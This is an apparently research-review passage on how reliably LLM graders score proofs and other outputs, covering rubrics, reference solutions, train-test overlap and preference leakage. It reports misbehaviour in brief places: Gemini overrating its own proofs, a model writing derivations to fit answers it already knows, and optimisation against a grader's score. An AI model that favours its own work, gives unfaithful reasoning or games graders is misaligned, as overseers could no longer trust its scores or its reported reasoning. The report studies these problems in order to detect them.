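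The other five graders did slightly worse with both the reference solution and the scheme than with the scheme alone. The instructions may partly explain this, because graders with only the scheme had to follow it exactly, while graders with both could credit other valid methods. When Ma and colleagues gave three of the graders both documents with stricter instructions, the errors were 1.095 for o3, 1.231 for Gemini and 1.266 for o4-mini, all slightly higher than with the scheme alone. So the reference solution gave no clear benefit once a grader had the scheme.

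The scheme mainly helped o3 use the scale as the experts did. Without the solution or the scheme, o3 scored proofs 0.92 points too high on average. It called one proof of Putnam 2022 problem B5 essentially correct and gave it 7 points, but when given both documents, it found a false inequality and gave the proof 1 point. However, o3 ranked the three proofs of each problem about equally well with the solution alone and with the scheme alone, with a Kendall's tau of 0.481 and 0.477 respectively. A worked solution can help a grader see which proof gets further, but it doesn't specify whether getting halfway is worth 1 point or 4.

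### When the experts use a different scheme

The experts in ProofBench had scored the proofs with the same schemes that the graders received. Ma and colleagues tested how much this mattered by giving o3 newly written schemes along with the reference solutions. Its error rose from 0.964 to 1.156 with schemes written by Gemini and to 1.196 with schemes o3 had written itself.

Those errors are still below the 1.330 that o3 reached with the reference solution alone. But the original schemes had lowered that error by 0.366 points, compared with 0.174 for the new Gemini schemes and 0.134 for the o3 schemes. More than half of the benefit therefore depended on having the same scheme that the experts had used.

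The new Gemini schemes came from the same model and the same prompt, so they were probably about as good as the originals. They also preserved the ranking of proofs, with a tau of 0.515 against 0.502. Two reasonable schemes can divide the seven points differently, and a grader that follows one will disagree with experts who followed the other. Ma and colleagues' result is therefore good evidence that a grader needs the experts' point values to reproduce their scores, but weaker evidence that it needs the criteria to recognise good reasoning.

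The experts could also consult an AI-generated judgment before settling on a score. If it influenced them, all the agreement figures may be somewhat too high.

### How ProofGrader works and where it fails

Ma and colleagues used these tests to design ProofGrader, which runs o3 five times with the reference solution, the marking scheme and the more flexible instructions, and usually takes the median score. Its error was 0.926 points, against an average of 0.981 for single runs, although the team chose the design using the same proofs. More elaborate procedures, in which the model listed errors first or criticised its own assessment, didn't improve on a single o3 run.

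ProofGrader's error of 0.926 also depends on which proofs it grades. Its error was only 0.431 on proofs by two small models, mostly because about 70% of those proofs deserved zero and were easy to recognise as wrong.

ProofGrader scored 10.8% of the ProofBench proofs more than a point too high and 12.2% more than a point too low. Ma and colleagues read 50 of the worst cases. Some proofs scored too high because they had the expected sections and lemmas, even though the central claim was false. In others, ProofGrader treated a fatal gap as a missing detail. DeepSeek-R1 based one proof on the claim that a certain function is never negative, and ProofGrader gave the proof partial credit even though the claim has simple counterexamples. Gemini based another on an elaborate "height function" but never checked that the paths it used do not cross, which the argument requires.

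When ProofGrader scored a proof too low, it had often applied the marking scheme literally. DeepSeek-R1 began one solution with wrong equations, started again and finished with a correct proof. The experts scored only the final proof, but ProofGrader also deducted points for the abandoned start. It could also deduct points twice for the same mistake, once for a missed checkpoint and again as a general deduction. In a geometry proof by o3, ProofGrader rejected everything that followed a mislabelled point because of that one error.

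### Choosing the best of 16 proofs

Ma and colleagues also tested whether finer scores help in choosing between proofs. For each of 29 problems from 2025, o3 wrote 16 proofs, and experts scored all 464. Each grader then picked the proof it had scored highest for each problem. ProofGrader's picks averaged 4.14 points out of 7, compared with 2.48 for a grader that only marked proofs right or wrong. Always picking the best available proof would have given 4.62, so ProofGrader closed 78% of the gap between the right-or-wrong grader and the best possible picks.

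If all 16 proofs are wrong, a right-or-wrong grader gives them all the same mark and can't identify the best one, even though one might deserve 3 points and another none. In ProofBench, o3's single proofs for problems from that year averaged about 2.8 points, so the right-or-wrong grader seems to have done no better than picking at random.

ProofGrader also combines five runs, so the comparison isn't purely between coarse and fine scores. An average of 4.14 could include many partly correct proofs, so it doesn't show how often ProofGrader picked a complete one. The average is a reasonable measure for training, where a slightly better wrong proof may still be worth rewarding. Someone who needs a correct proof would want to know the share of picks that earned full marks.

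### Why do the two studies disagree?

The most plausible explanation is that many exam questions have a decisive answer. If an official answer lists two causes, a grader can compare a response with it directly. A proof may have no final answer to compare, and even a complete reference solution does not determine how many points an incomplete attempt deserves. Lin's results fit this explanation, since removing the official answer hurt grading most on questions that graders could not answer themselves.

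Two smaller results also fit. *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (2026) compared model graders with human ones on computer science exams. Among 100 students, Gemini 3 Flash had a mean absolute error of 1.23 points on the exam total. Removing the breakdown of points barely changed the error (1.25), but removing the reference solution raised it to 1.63. *Automated Multiple Mini Interview (MMI) Scoring* (2026) replaced a detailed rubric with a generic one for student essays, which have no answer key. On one set, the weighted kappa between Llama 4 and human raters fell from 0.638 to 0.561. A result on university proofs fits less well. GPT-5.2 Pro agreed with experts nearly equally under the two rubrics that Gonzalez and colleagues tested.

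The two studies also used different standards. Lin measured agreement only among models, while Ma and colleagues measured agreement with experts. Agreement among models can be misleading. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) reports that clarifying a rubric without using human labels made model graders agree more with one another but no more with people. However, the computer science result shows the same pattern as Lin's even though it used human markers as the standard, so the choice of standard can't explain the whole conflict.

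The choice may also bias the comparison in either direction. Ospanov and colleagues hid the marking scheme from models grading olympiad proofs. On proofs marked by people, this changed the models' agreement with one another more than their agreement with people. On a second set, where the reference marks came from models that had used a rubric, the graders' average correlation with one another fell from 0.63 to 0.54, while their correlation with the reference marks fell further, from about 0.67 to 0.45.

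The size of the studies matters mostly for Lin's negative result. A drop from 0.888 to 0.628 is large, but with 12 questions a moderate benefit from the criteria could easily go unnoticed. In fact, when Lin removed the criteria, the average gap between the highest and lowest score for the same answer grew from 0.122 to 0.145 of full marks.

The responses also differed in quality, and rules for dividing up points matter much more when most responses are incomplete. Lin's solvers earned between 79% and 93% of the marks on average, so few of their answers needed careful partial credit. In ProofBench, even the strongest solvers earned 6 or more points on fewer than 30% of the problems.

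### Outcome scores in finer units

If the accuracy of the grading comes mostly from the answer key, a detailed rubric may still measure outcomes rather than reasoning. Suppose a physics question asks for a speed, a force and an energy, worth two points each, and the grader only compares each result with its reference answer. The score can take four values instead of two, but each part is still single-answer grading, so it produces the same false positives and gives no credit for good working that leads to a wrong result.

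Lin's results don't prove that the graders worked this way. The official answer to a geography question may be an explanation, and a model may judge the reasoning in a response without written criteria. A more direct test would keep the results in each response but replace the working with an invalid derivation. If the scores stayed the same, the rubric would be measuring outcomes, no matter how many points it had.

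The ProofBench schemes go further by giving points for intermediate claims and requiring proofs of some of them. But a grader can still find those claims in a proof without checking how they connect, as ProofGrader did when it gave points to false proofs that had the expected structure.

### Should a model write the rubric?

The model-written schemes in ProofBench were fairly good. Two experts rated 36 of them from 0 to 3, and 35 got at least 2 from both. Their main complaint was that many schemes gave credit for stating a lemma or formula without proving anything. The schemes also tended to follow the official solution. For one olympiad problem that asked for a bound, the official human scheme gave partial credit for proving a weaker bound by any method, while the model's scheme gave credit for steps of the official proof.

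Gemini had a correct solution when it wrote those schemes. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that models write much worse rubrics when they have only the task. The benchmark has 1,147 pairs of responses, each with a human label for the better one. Annotators wrote a short list of yes-or-no criteria for each instruction without seeing the responses, and seven models then judged the pairs. DeepSeek-V3.2 chose correctly 38.8% of the time with no rubric, 57.8% with criteria it had written and 84.9% with the human criteria. All seven models were less accurate with their own criteria than with the human ones, by 22 to 28 points overall and around 27 for most.

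In one example, a user asks how much 120,000 will grow in 30 years but gives no interest rate. The human-written rubric requires the response to notice the missing rate and ask for it. The model's rubric checked the arithmetic, so a response that assumed 3% scored higher than one that asked. The best of five methods for writing criteria recovered only 53.8% of the human ones, and writing more criteria didn't help. With two human criteria chosen at random, Gemini 3 Flash's grading accuracy was 75.4%, compared with 58.0% when it used its own criteria.

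The gap would probably be smaller on ordinary responses. Zhang and colleagues kept difficult pairs. In many of them, the worse response was longer, better formatted or more confidently worded, which is why some models did worse than the 50% expected from guessing. The benchmark also tests choices between two responses, so the 27 points are percentage points of accuracy, not an error in rubric scores.

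Judges still made some errors with human criteria. One noted that a response lacked the complete code the rubric required, but chose it anyway because it explained the problem better.

A person can also improve a rubric that a model drafted. *Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation Using an LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) tested this on code changes. The grader's kappa with human raters was only 0.38 with the draft rubrics, and it rose substantially after experts revised them.

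### Repairing a rubric with real attempts

*RubricCraft* (Hasanbeig, Gupta et al., 2026) looks for faults in a rubric by applying it to several attempts at the same task. Suppose a user asks for a column of totals in a spreadsheet. One attempt uses formulas and another pastes in the same numbers as fixed values. If the rubric checks only the numbers, both get full marks, although only the formulas will update when the data change. Comparing the attempts reveals the missing criterion. It can also reveal criteria that fail good work, never distinguish between attempts, or are too vague to check. A model then rewrites the faulty criteria, and the system grades attempts with the revised rubric.

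On 259 spreadsheet tasks, the resulting rubrics passed 29.5% of the wrong outputs and failed none of the 190 outputs that the benchmark's own checker accepted. Rubrics that the same model had written from the task and the original spreadsheet passed 42.6% of the wrong outputs.

The repairs don't explain this improvement. Across three gradings of GPT-6 Astra's outputs, the grader passed 32.1% of wrong outputs with the repaired rubrics, 32.7% with the unrepaired first drafts, and 47.3% with the simple rubrics. The repairs in this version used only one attempt per task. RubricCraft's first drafts already had a major advantage because the model that wrote them could see how the correct spreadsheet differed from the original. As in Lin's study, access to the answer seems to have mattered most, although here the rubric writer, rather than the grader, used it.

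Using attempts from three different models led to rubric repairs on other tasks. AI agents audited 19 of these repairs and judged 11 helpful and 4 harmful. They also found errors in the supposedly correct reference spreadsheet for 11 of the 19 tasks. The rubrics repaired this way still passed 40.6% of GPT-6 Astra's wrong outputs. Some of those outputs may have been right where the reference was wrong. In other cases, the repair made the rubric pass a mistake that all three models shared.

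### Fixed and flexible rubrics

Even a well-written rubric can be too rigid for a valid but unusual solution. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI Grading on Real-World Handwritten College Mathematics*, tried to avoid this by grading each answer with two rubrics. They used GPT-4.1-mini to transcribe and grade handwritten calculus quizzes from nearly 800 students. The model gave one score for the steps listed in a fixed rubric and another for the overall soundness of the reasoning under a flexible rubric, and the higher score counted.

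One question asked for the sum of 2ⁿ⁻¹/3ⁿ⁺³ from n = 3 to infinity. The first term is 4/729 and each term is 2/3 of the one before, so the sum is (4/729)/(1 − 2/3) = 4/243. A student wrote the equivalent expression (2²/3⁶)/(1 − 2/3) but surrounded it with confusing notation and did not simplify it. Under the fixed rubric, the answer earned 2 out of 3 points: one for the ratio and half a point each for the first term and the sum. It earned all 3 under the flexible rubric, and the teaching assistant also gave it 3.

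On the four quizzes tested, the higher of the two rubrics' scores was closer to the teaching assistants' scores than either rubric's score alone. Across the study, however, the model's scores averaged 0.40 points lower than the assistants', so any rule that raised scores would tend to reduce the difference, even if it didn't identify valid reasoning any better.

The same issue affects Ma and colleagues' comparison of strict and flexible instructions. Strict instructions lowered the scores of all three graders and made them all worse at ranking proofs of the same problem. They reduced the error for Gemini and o4-mini, which had been scoring proofs 0.6 to 0.8 points too high, but increased it for o3. The team suggests that weaker graders need firmer guidance, but the apparent benefit for Gemini and o4-mini may come mostly from correcting their inflated scores.

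Independent reviewers judged 10.7% of the calculus evaluations incorrect. Apart from misread handwriting, Yu and colleagues found two main causes. The grader penalised valid methods that the rubric did not list, and it credited answers that followed familiar steps but contained incorrect reasoning. Taking the higher of the two rubric scores helps with unlisted methods but makes undeserved credit more likely, because an unsound answer needs to satisfy only one rubric.

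## Does a grader trained on a benchmark's own data look better than it is?

A grader trained on a benchmark's own data usually does look better than it is. Developers often train a grader on some of a benchmark's marked solutions and test it on the rest. Its agreement with those remaining marks is a fair estimate of how it will do on similar solutions, but tends to be too high for new problems, new solvers or another benchmark. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* that trained graders were about five percentage points less accurate on new mathematics questions than on questions from their training data. The graders still did far better than the same models before training, so training did improve them, but by less than the test suggested.

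### How a test can overlap with training

The most common overlap is in the problems. Suppose each problem in a benchmark has m solutions, and the developer puts a random share t of all solutions into training. The chance that the grader has trained on at least one other solution to a given test problem is about

1 − (1 − t)ᵐ⁻¹.

If each problem has three solutions and a random 80% of all solutions are used for training, about 96% of the test solutions will be for problems that also appear in the training data, even though the solutions themselves are new.

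A grader trained on a benchmark's problems can score well on that benchmark without reading the solutions. Suppose solvers succeed in 90% of their attempts at half of the problems and in 10% of their attempts at the other half. A grader that learns which problems are easy can pass every solution to those and fail all the others. It will agree with people 90% of the time and have a kappa of 0.8, but what it learned won't help it grade solutions to new problems.

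Graders can also learn the habits of particular solvers. If one solver tends to write "clearly" when it skips a hard step, a grader may learn to fail solutions that contain the word. The rule stops working when a new solver uses "clearly" in sound proofs.

Sharing annotators or marking schemes between the training data and the test can also inflate a grader's score, though less obviously. One group of examiners may accept a theorem without proof while another deducts two points. A grader trained on the first group's marks learns that convention and scores higher on a test marked by the same people. Even an untrained grader does better with the examiners' scheme, as replacing the marking schemes in ProofBench showed.

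Measured agreement can also be too high because a developer chose the grader's prompt, model or pass mark using the test data. Suppose ten prompts would each agree with people on 80% of solutions in the long run. On a test of 200 solutions, each prompt's measured agreement has a standard error of 2.8 points. If the errors were independent, the best of the ten would score about 84% on average, by luck. Testing all ten on the same solutions usually reduces this effect, because their errors are then correlated. To guard against this problem, Ren and colleagues also reported their hacking detector's accuracy on solutions they had not used for tuning.

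The overlap is hardest to see when a new benchmark reuses material from an old training set, because a developer may have trained a grader on the benchmark's problems without ever opening the benchmark.

### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented. A benchmark has 200 problems, and each of five solvers gives one solution to every problem, for a total of 1,000 solutions. A developer trains a grader on a random 800 of them, then gives it four tests of 100 solutions each. Before training, the same model agreed with experts on 68% of the solutions in every test.

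After training, the grader gets 70 verdicts right in each test by checking the argument. Any other correct verdicts depend on what it learned about the benchmark's marking conventions, the solvers' habits and the individual problems.

| Test solutions | From checking the argument | From marking conventions | From solvers' habits | From familiar problems | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random remaining solutions | 70 | 8 | 6 | 8 | 92% |
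| New problems | 70 | 8 | 6 | 0 | 84% |
| New problems and new solvers | 70 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 78% |
| New benchmark | 70 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 70% |

Training appears to add 24 points on the random split but adds only 2 on a new benchmark. All four figures are correct, but they apply to different uses. A teacher reusing the same problems with similar students can expect about 92%, while someone who wants a general grader of proofs can expect 70%.

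In practice, the tests would also differ in difficulty. The grader could then fall from 92% to 70% because the new solutions were harder to grade, even if it had learned nothing specific to the benchmark. Testing the untrained model on the same solutions helps separate the two explanations.

### Early trained graders on each other's tests

Around 2023, several groups trained small open models to replace GPT-4 as a grader. Each grader came close to GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 on a test set built much like its training data. *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation* (Huang, Qu and colleagues, 2024) tested four of these graders on one another's test sets.

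Prometheus is a grader that scores one response at a time. On its own test, its scores had a correlation of 0.864 with the reference scores, compared with 0.742 for GPT-4. On the test set of another grader, JudgeLM, the task was to pick the better of two responses. Prometheus scored the two separately and gave the better one the higher score 54.2% of the time, compared with 84.2% for GPT-4. JudgeLM was right 82.4% of the time on its own test, but its scores had a correlation of only 0.398 with the reference scores on Prometheus's test.

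The graders whose scores dropped faced an unfamiliar task as well as unfamiliar data, since JudgeLM had learned to compare responses and Prometheus to score them one at a time. GPT-4 also had an advantage, because it had supplied the reference labels for both tests. The results were closer on the human-labeled test set of another grader, PandaLM. GPT-4 was right on 75.8% of the pairs, PandaLM on 69.0% and JudgeLM on 68.2%. Auto-J, a different grader, beat PandaLM on this test with 72.2%, so training on similar data did not always give the highest score.

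Huang and colleagues also trained new graders on each of the four datasets to see how much ability the tests required. One was DeBERTa, a text classifier about a twentieth the size of the language models. On JudgeLM's test, DeBERTa was right 81.3% of the time, compared with 82.4% for a language model trained on the same data. DeBERTa fell well behind only on Auto-J's data, where it scored 31.7% and the language model 47.6%, possibly because many of the texts were too long for DeBERTa.

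The graders' scores also agreed more with each other than with GPT-4's. On Prometheus's test, the scores from DeBERTa and two versions of the language model correlated at 0.95 to 0.98 with one another, but only at about 0.63 with GPT-4's. Huang and colleagues concluded that training had turned the language models into "task-specific" classifiers that overfitted their training data.

The experiment shows that a high score on most of these tests required little more than a small classifier could learn from the training set, though it doesn't prove that the language models used the same cues as DeBERTa. Another test used pairs in which the wrong response was more fluent or detailed than the right one. The four original graders chose correctly in 17% to 47% of cases, worse than guessing, while GPT-4 did so in 64% to 77%.

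Some of the graders had also stopped responding to changes in their instructions. When Auto-J had to detect invented facts in answers to questions, it was right 58.3% of the time with instructions written for that task and 59.6% with its ordinary instructions. This is a serious fault because a grader that has it can't apply a new rubric, however well it matches people on the old one. All four graders are now obsolete, but the same experiment would be informative for a newer one.

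### New questions and newer solvers

Singh and colleagues separated the effect of familiar questions from that of familiar solvers. They used two datasets, one of olympiad-style mathematics and one of multiple-choice questions from many subjects. Each test item paired a correct response with an incorrect one from the same solver, so the grader could not succeed just by recognising the better solver. A grader got credit only if it chose the correct response in both possible orders. A grader that guessed independently each time would get credit for 25% of pairs.

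The team trained graders from three models with 8 to 24 billion parameters. They trained one version of each grader on responses from older, weaker solvers, which answered 17% to 26% of the mathematics questions correctly in a single attempt, and another on responses from newer solvers, which answered 42% to 50% correctly. They then tested the graders on new responses to the training questions and on responses to questions not used in training.

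The table gives the mathematics results for the largest grader, Mistral-24B, after direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to prefer good outputs to bad ones.

| Test responses | Untrained | Trained on older solvers | Trained on newer solvers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training questions, older solvers | 41.0% | 76.6% | 73.8% |
| Training questions, newer solvers | 37.7% | 72.2% | 79.1% |
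| New questions, older solvers | 40.8% | 68.6% | 66.3% |
| New questions, newer solvers | 38.0% | 65.4% | 69.7% |

A developer who trained this grader on older solvers' responses and tested it on familiar questions would report 76.6% accuracy. On new questions answered by newer solvers, its accuracy was 11 points lower, at 65.4%, but still 27 points higher than the untrained model's on the same responses.

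The trained mathematics graders were clearly more accurate on questions they had seen in training than on new ones. Across 18 graders (three models, three training methods and two groups of solvers), the gap averaged 4.9 points on responses from the solvers they had trained on, and the largest was 10.2 points. The untrained models' accuracy differed by only 0.3 points between the two sets of questions, so the new questions were not noticeably harder.

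The graders had not seen the test responses before, so they can't have memorised the verdicts, but they may have learned the answers to the questions. The final answer alone determined which response in each pair counted as correct, so a grader that remembered the answer could pick the correct response without following the reasoning. Singh and colleagues didn't test this explanation, but their instructions told the grader to prefer a correct final answer if both responses had flawed reasoning.

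Every grader trained on older solvers' responses was less accurate on newer solvers' responses, and Singh and colleagues conclude that such graders struggle with newer solvers. On new mathematics questions, these graders' accuracy fell by an average of 3.6 points, but the untrained models' accuracy also fell, by an average of 3.5 points. Most of the drop may therefore have occurred because stronger solvers' errors are harder to spot, whatever the grader was trained on.

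Better evidence comes from changing the training data while keeping the test the same. When grading newer solvers' answers to new questions, graders trained on newer solvers' responses were 4.1 points more accurate on average than graders trained on older solvers' responses. When grading older solvers' responses, the graders trained on newer ones were 1.1 points less accurate. Each group therefore had an advantage on the kind of solver it was trained on.

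The paper also states that retraining on newer solvers helped larger graders more, citing a 7.6-point gain for Mistral-24B with direct preference optimisation. But its table of raw scores shows a 4.4-point gain for that grader. The 7.6-point gain is for Ministral-8B, a smaller model trained with a different method, so the evidence that larger graders benefit more is weak.

Updating an old grader helped less than training a new one. After an extra round of training on newer solvers, the three graders tested gained 3.3, 0.0 and 0.7 points on new questions answered by those solvers. Training from scratch on the newer solvers produced gains of 4.3 to 7.0 points. The extra round was shorter, which may explain some of the difference.

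All the new questions came from the same two datasets as the training questions, so the study didn't test the graders on a new benchmark. The losses also varied by subject. The Mistral grader trained on newer solvers lost 3.4 points on new multiple-choice questions and 9.4 points on new mathematics questions.

### A benchmark made from a training set

Many process reward models are trained on PRM800K, a set of step labels that Lightman and colleagues released. *PRMBENCH* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2025) tests such models using data from the same set. Song, Su and colleagues took fully correct solutions from both the training and test sets of PRM800K and had GPT-4o insert faults, such as a redundant step, a contradiction or a missing condition. Volunteers checked a tenth of the benchmark's 6,216 items and judged more than 92% of the changes correct.

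If a process reward model was trained on PRM800K, its training data may include the problem and the original solution, with every step labelled as good. The model could then flag the altered step only because it differs from the training text. Keeping PRM800K's test set out of training wouldn't fully prevent this, since Song and colleagues used solutions from both the training and test sets.

The overlap did not guarantee a high score. Llemma-PRM800k-7B, which is named after the dataset, scored 52.0, below the average of 57.7 for the open process reward models and far below the human score of 83.8. But the model might have scored even lower without the overlap. A fair estimate of the overlap's effect would compare two models that differ only in whether they trained on the reused problems.

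Pisano and Navigli (2026), in *Process Reward Models Meet Planning*, left all models trained on PRM800K out of their PRMBench results because of the overlap between the two datasets. ProcessBench, a test of finding the first error in a solution, uses problems from the test set of MATH, a collection of competition problems. Some of these problems also appear in PRM800K, so they removed them before training.

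But this precaution works only if developers disclose their training data. The PRMBench comparison still includes Skywork-PRM-7B, whose developers gave no details of its training, and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which was trained on a private dataset. Readers cannot check whether either model was trained on PRM800K.

The paper also gives a useful example of testing at increasing distances from the training data. Pisano and Navigli generated planning problems, such as stacking blocks or moving objects between rooms. A program checked whether each action was possible and whether it belonged to a shortest solution, so the step labels didn't depend on human or model judgment. They trained on ten kinds of problem and kept an eleventh, called Rooms, for testing.

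The table compares two graders built from the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. One was trained on PRM800K alone, and the other on PRM800K plus the planning problems. The scores combine accuracy at finding the first error in faulty solutions with accuracy at accepting correct ones. MR-Ben tests the same skill across several subjects, including medicine and physics.

| Test | PRM800K only | With planning problems | Gain |
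|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar kinds of planning problem | 54.6 | 90.8 | 36.2 |
| Rooms | 25.7 | 80.7 | 55.0 |
| ProcessBench | 60.6 | 62.9 | 2.3 |
| MR-Ben | 30.9 | 36.8 | 5.9 |

The gain on Rooms shows that the grader had learned more than the ten kinds of problem in its training data. But the software that generated the training data also generated the Rooms problems, using similar sentence templates and the same labeling rules. On solutions written by language models, the gain was only 2 to 6 points, so a new category of problem from the same generator is a much easier test than a new benchmark. The smaller gains are still worthwhile, and they better indicate how much training on the planning problems would help on ordinary solutions.

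### What did the ReasoningMath-Plus grader train on?

The process reward model in ReasoningMath-Plus, the benchmark with a skeleton of steps for each problem, is a borderline case because the paper describes the model's training in two ways. The abstract and introduction imply that Zheng and colleagues trained it on the benchmark's own annotations. If so, they would have used the benchmark's 150 problems for both training and testing, and the paper does not describe splitting the problems between the two.

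The methods section gives a different and much more specific account. It describes 2,500 problems sampled from five other datasets and 35,000 solutions written by 14 language models. Gemini 3 Pro labelled the steps, and about 33,000 solutions remained after filtering. This account is probably correct. If so, the training problems came from outside the benchmark, and there was no need to split the benchmark's own solutions.

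However, the same models may have written both the grader's training solutions and the 2,100 solutions in the benchmark test. Each set came from 14 models. If they are the same 14, the grader was trained on the style of every model it was later tested on, and its correlation of 0.60 with human scores would be a poor guide to how well it grades other models' solutions.

The team had also compared several graders on those 2,100 benchmark solutions and picked Gemini 3 Pro because its scores agreed best with people's, with a correlation of 0.64. The team then used Gemini both to label the training data and as a grader in the final results. Picking the grader with the highest correlation probably inflated Gemini's figure only slightly. If the solutions were independent, the standard error of the correlation would be about 0.01. Solutions to the same problem are not independent, but even if the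 test were only as informative as 150 independent solutions, the standard error would be about 0.05. Choosing the best of three equally good graders would then inflate the correlation by about 0.04 on average.

The penalty for early errors also came partly from the test data, since Zheng and colleagues based it on where the 14 models first went wrong. Adding this penalty and the one for length raised the trained grader's correlation with human scores from 0.604 to 0.633. They report choosing the penalty sizes on separate validation data, and the error positions didn't come from the human scores, so this overlap is milder than training on those scores. Confirming such a small gain would still require a test on new solutions.

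### Did ProofGrader see its test data?

Gonzalez and colleagues describe ProofGrader as fine-tuned, but Ma and colleagues state that they didn't train a model. They searched for the combination of model, documents, instructions and procedure that gave the lowest error on ProofBench. In symbols, the chosen configuration was

c* = the c that minimises the average of L(E_c(p, s), y),

where E_c(p, s) is the score that configuration c gives to solution s of problem p, y is the experts' score, and L measures the difference. The average runs over a set that the paper calls D_test. The reported error of 0.926 points comes from the same ProofBench proofs, so it is the best result of a search and not an independent test.

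The inflation is probably small, perhaps a few hundredths of a point. The 95% interval for a single o3 run was about 0.12 points either side of its error, which implies a standard error of 0.06. The main comparison had 24 combinations of model and documents. If all 24 had been equally good and their measured errors independent, the lowest would have looked about 0.12 points too good. The actual inflation is probably smaller because errors ranged from 0.96 to 3.00, so only a few combinations could have won by luck. Their measured errors were also correlated, because all of them graded the same proofs.

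The experiment on choosing the best of 16 proofs is a partly independent check. Ma and colleagues describe its dataset as distinct from ProofBench. The proofs, all written by o3, were new, but the 29 problems date from 2025 and ProofBench also includes problems from that year, so some problems may be in both datasets.

The four main designs finished in the same order as before. From best to worst, they were five runs, a single run with both documents, a single run with only the reference solution, and a run with neither. This suggests the search had found real differences between the designs. But the experiment didn't test a new solver, since its proofs came from o3, which had also written a third of the proofs in ProofBench. A single o3 run had been less accurate on o3's proofs (an average error of 1.12 points) than on those by Gemini (0.78) or DeepSeek-R1 (0.99), so the experiment did not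 use the solver whose proofs were easiest to grade. It measured the quality of the chosen proofs and did not produce a new estimate of the average grading error.

### When training on similar data is appropriate

Training a grader on a benchmark's own data is appropriate if the grader will later mark the same kind of problems under the same conventions. A university that marks the same induction problems every year has good reason to train on earlier students' proofs, and should test the grader on proofs from later students. In work on induction proofs, trained graders did better than people with only light training in marking.

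A trained grader can also transfer to new solvers, as Self-Judge did. The graders in Singh and colleagues' study kept most of their advantage over the untrained models when grading new questions and newer solvers. Deciding not to train a grader because its test score might be inflated would have meant losing that improvement.

Another option is to use a trained grader only on cases that its training data prepared it to judge. Huang and colleagues kept the half of the trained graders' verdicts with the highest confidence and sent the other half of the cases to GPT-4. With JudgeLM, this halved the number of calls to GPT-4, and average accuracy over four tests was 77.5%, compared with 78.9% for GPT-4 alone and 69.7% for JudgeLM alone. The method depends on the grader being less confident on unfamiliar material, which developers would need to check for each new use.

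### Preference leakage is a different problem

Overlap between a grader's training data and the test data makes the grader look more accurate than it is. Preference leakage, which inflates the solver's score instead, can occur when the solver has learned from text written by the grader or a closely related model. The solver then produces the kind of response the grader prefers, and the grader gives it more credit than an independent expert would.

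A grader that has never seen the benchmark could still favour a solver that learned from the grader's outputs, so keeping the problems out of the grader's training doesn't remove this bias. Average agreement may not reveal it. If a grader adds five points to one solver's scores and marks the other nine accurately, its average error across the ten solvers is half a point, but the favoured solver could move from fifth place to first.

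Researchers can detect the bias by comparing the grader's errors for each solver. In ProofBench, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored its own proofs 1.42 points too high on average and o3's proofs 0.09 points too low, a difference of 1.51. The other two graders in this comparison also overrated Gemini's proofs relative to o3's, but by only about 0.7 points. About half of the difference may therefore have come from how convincing Gemini's proofs looked, and the rest from Gemini favouring its own work. The o3 grader showed no such favouritism and scored its own proofs 0.37 points too low.

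In these cases, models grade themselves, which differs slightly from preference leakage, but the same comparison works for both. Singh and colleagues reduced the risk by not using a grader's base model as one of its solvers.

### Choosing a split and reporting it

Developers should split the data before they train the grader or try any prompts. The test set should differ from the training data in the same ways as the work the grader will later score, so the right split depends on what the grader is for.

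| Intended use | What to keep out of training and tuning |
|---|---|
| More solutions to the same problems by the same solvers | The test solutions |
| New problems from the same source | Every solution to the test problems, and any near-copies of those problems |
| Future solvers | All solutions by the test solvers and closely related models |
| Other benchmarks | A whole benchmark, including its marking schemes and examiners' scores |

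A grader meant for future solvers will often face new problems too, so its test set should contain no solvers or problems from its training data. Developers should choose settings, such as the prompt or pass mark, on a separate development set. If they change a setting because of test results, the test set has become development data, and the final figure should come from a new test set.

The number of problems matters more than the number of solutions. With m solutions per problem and a correlation of ρ between the grader's errors on the same problem, N solutions are worth about

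N / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

independent ones. If 500 solutions cover only 20 problems and ρ is 0.2, they are worth about 86. A margin of error that treats them as 500 independent tests would be less than half as wide as it should be.

A grader that wasn't trained on a benchmark's data may still have seen its problems in pretraining. In ProofBench, the models solving the problems scored lower on those released after their training data ended. The newer problems may have been harder, but the models may also have seen the older ones. Testing graders on recent problems reduces the risk that they have already seen them.

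A report on a trained grader should list its training datasets and their sources, because a benchmark like PRMBench can reuse them under another name. It should state who marked the training and test solutions, which solvers wrote them, and how many settings the developers tried. It should also compare the trained model's score with the untrained model's score on the same test and with the score from passing or failing everything. If the grader uses a rubric, the report should include agreement on each criterion.

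STREAM, a reporting standard for evaluations of chemical and biological risks, asks developers who use an automated grader to describe the grader and how they validated it. This description is more useful if it also identifies the validation data, because 90% agreement on new solutions to problems in the grader's training data may be weaker evidence than 80% agreement on new problems with solutions from solvers absent from that data.

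## Does a high rubric score show how the model reached its answer?

Even a grader that agrees with experts on new problems and new solvers judges only the text it receives. A high score from such a grader is good evidence that the written argument is sound, but weaker evidence that the model used that argument to reach its answer, because a model may already have the answer and write a derivation to fit it. The evidence can weaken further when developers train a model to raise the score.

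### From a sound solution to the model's reasoning

The inference from the score to the model's reasoning has four premises:

1. The solution has a high rubric score.
2. Solutions with high scores are sound.
3. The model worked through the steps that it wrote.
4. The answer depended on those steps, so a different result at one of them could have changed it.

Comparing the grader with experts tests whether high-scoring solutions are sound. It doesn't test either of the two claims about the model that faithfulness requires.

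Suppose a model is asked to multiply 17 by 24. It writes 17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 68, then adds them to get 408. Any reasonable rubric would give this full marks. But a model that recalled 408 from its training data could write the same lines as one that needed them to find the answer.

To tell the two apart, a researcher could change 68 to 78 in the text and have the model continue from there. If the model then writes 418, its answer depended on that line. If it writes 408, the result is ambiguous, because the model may not have used the line or may have corrected the mistake. *Lie to Me* (2026), a study of faithfulness in reasoning models, describes similar experiments by Lanham and colleagues, who cut short or reworded the written reasoning of Claude models, or inserted mistakes into it.

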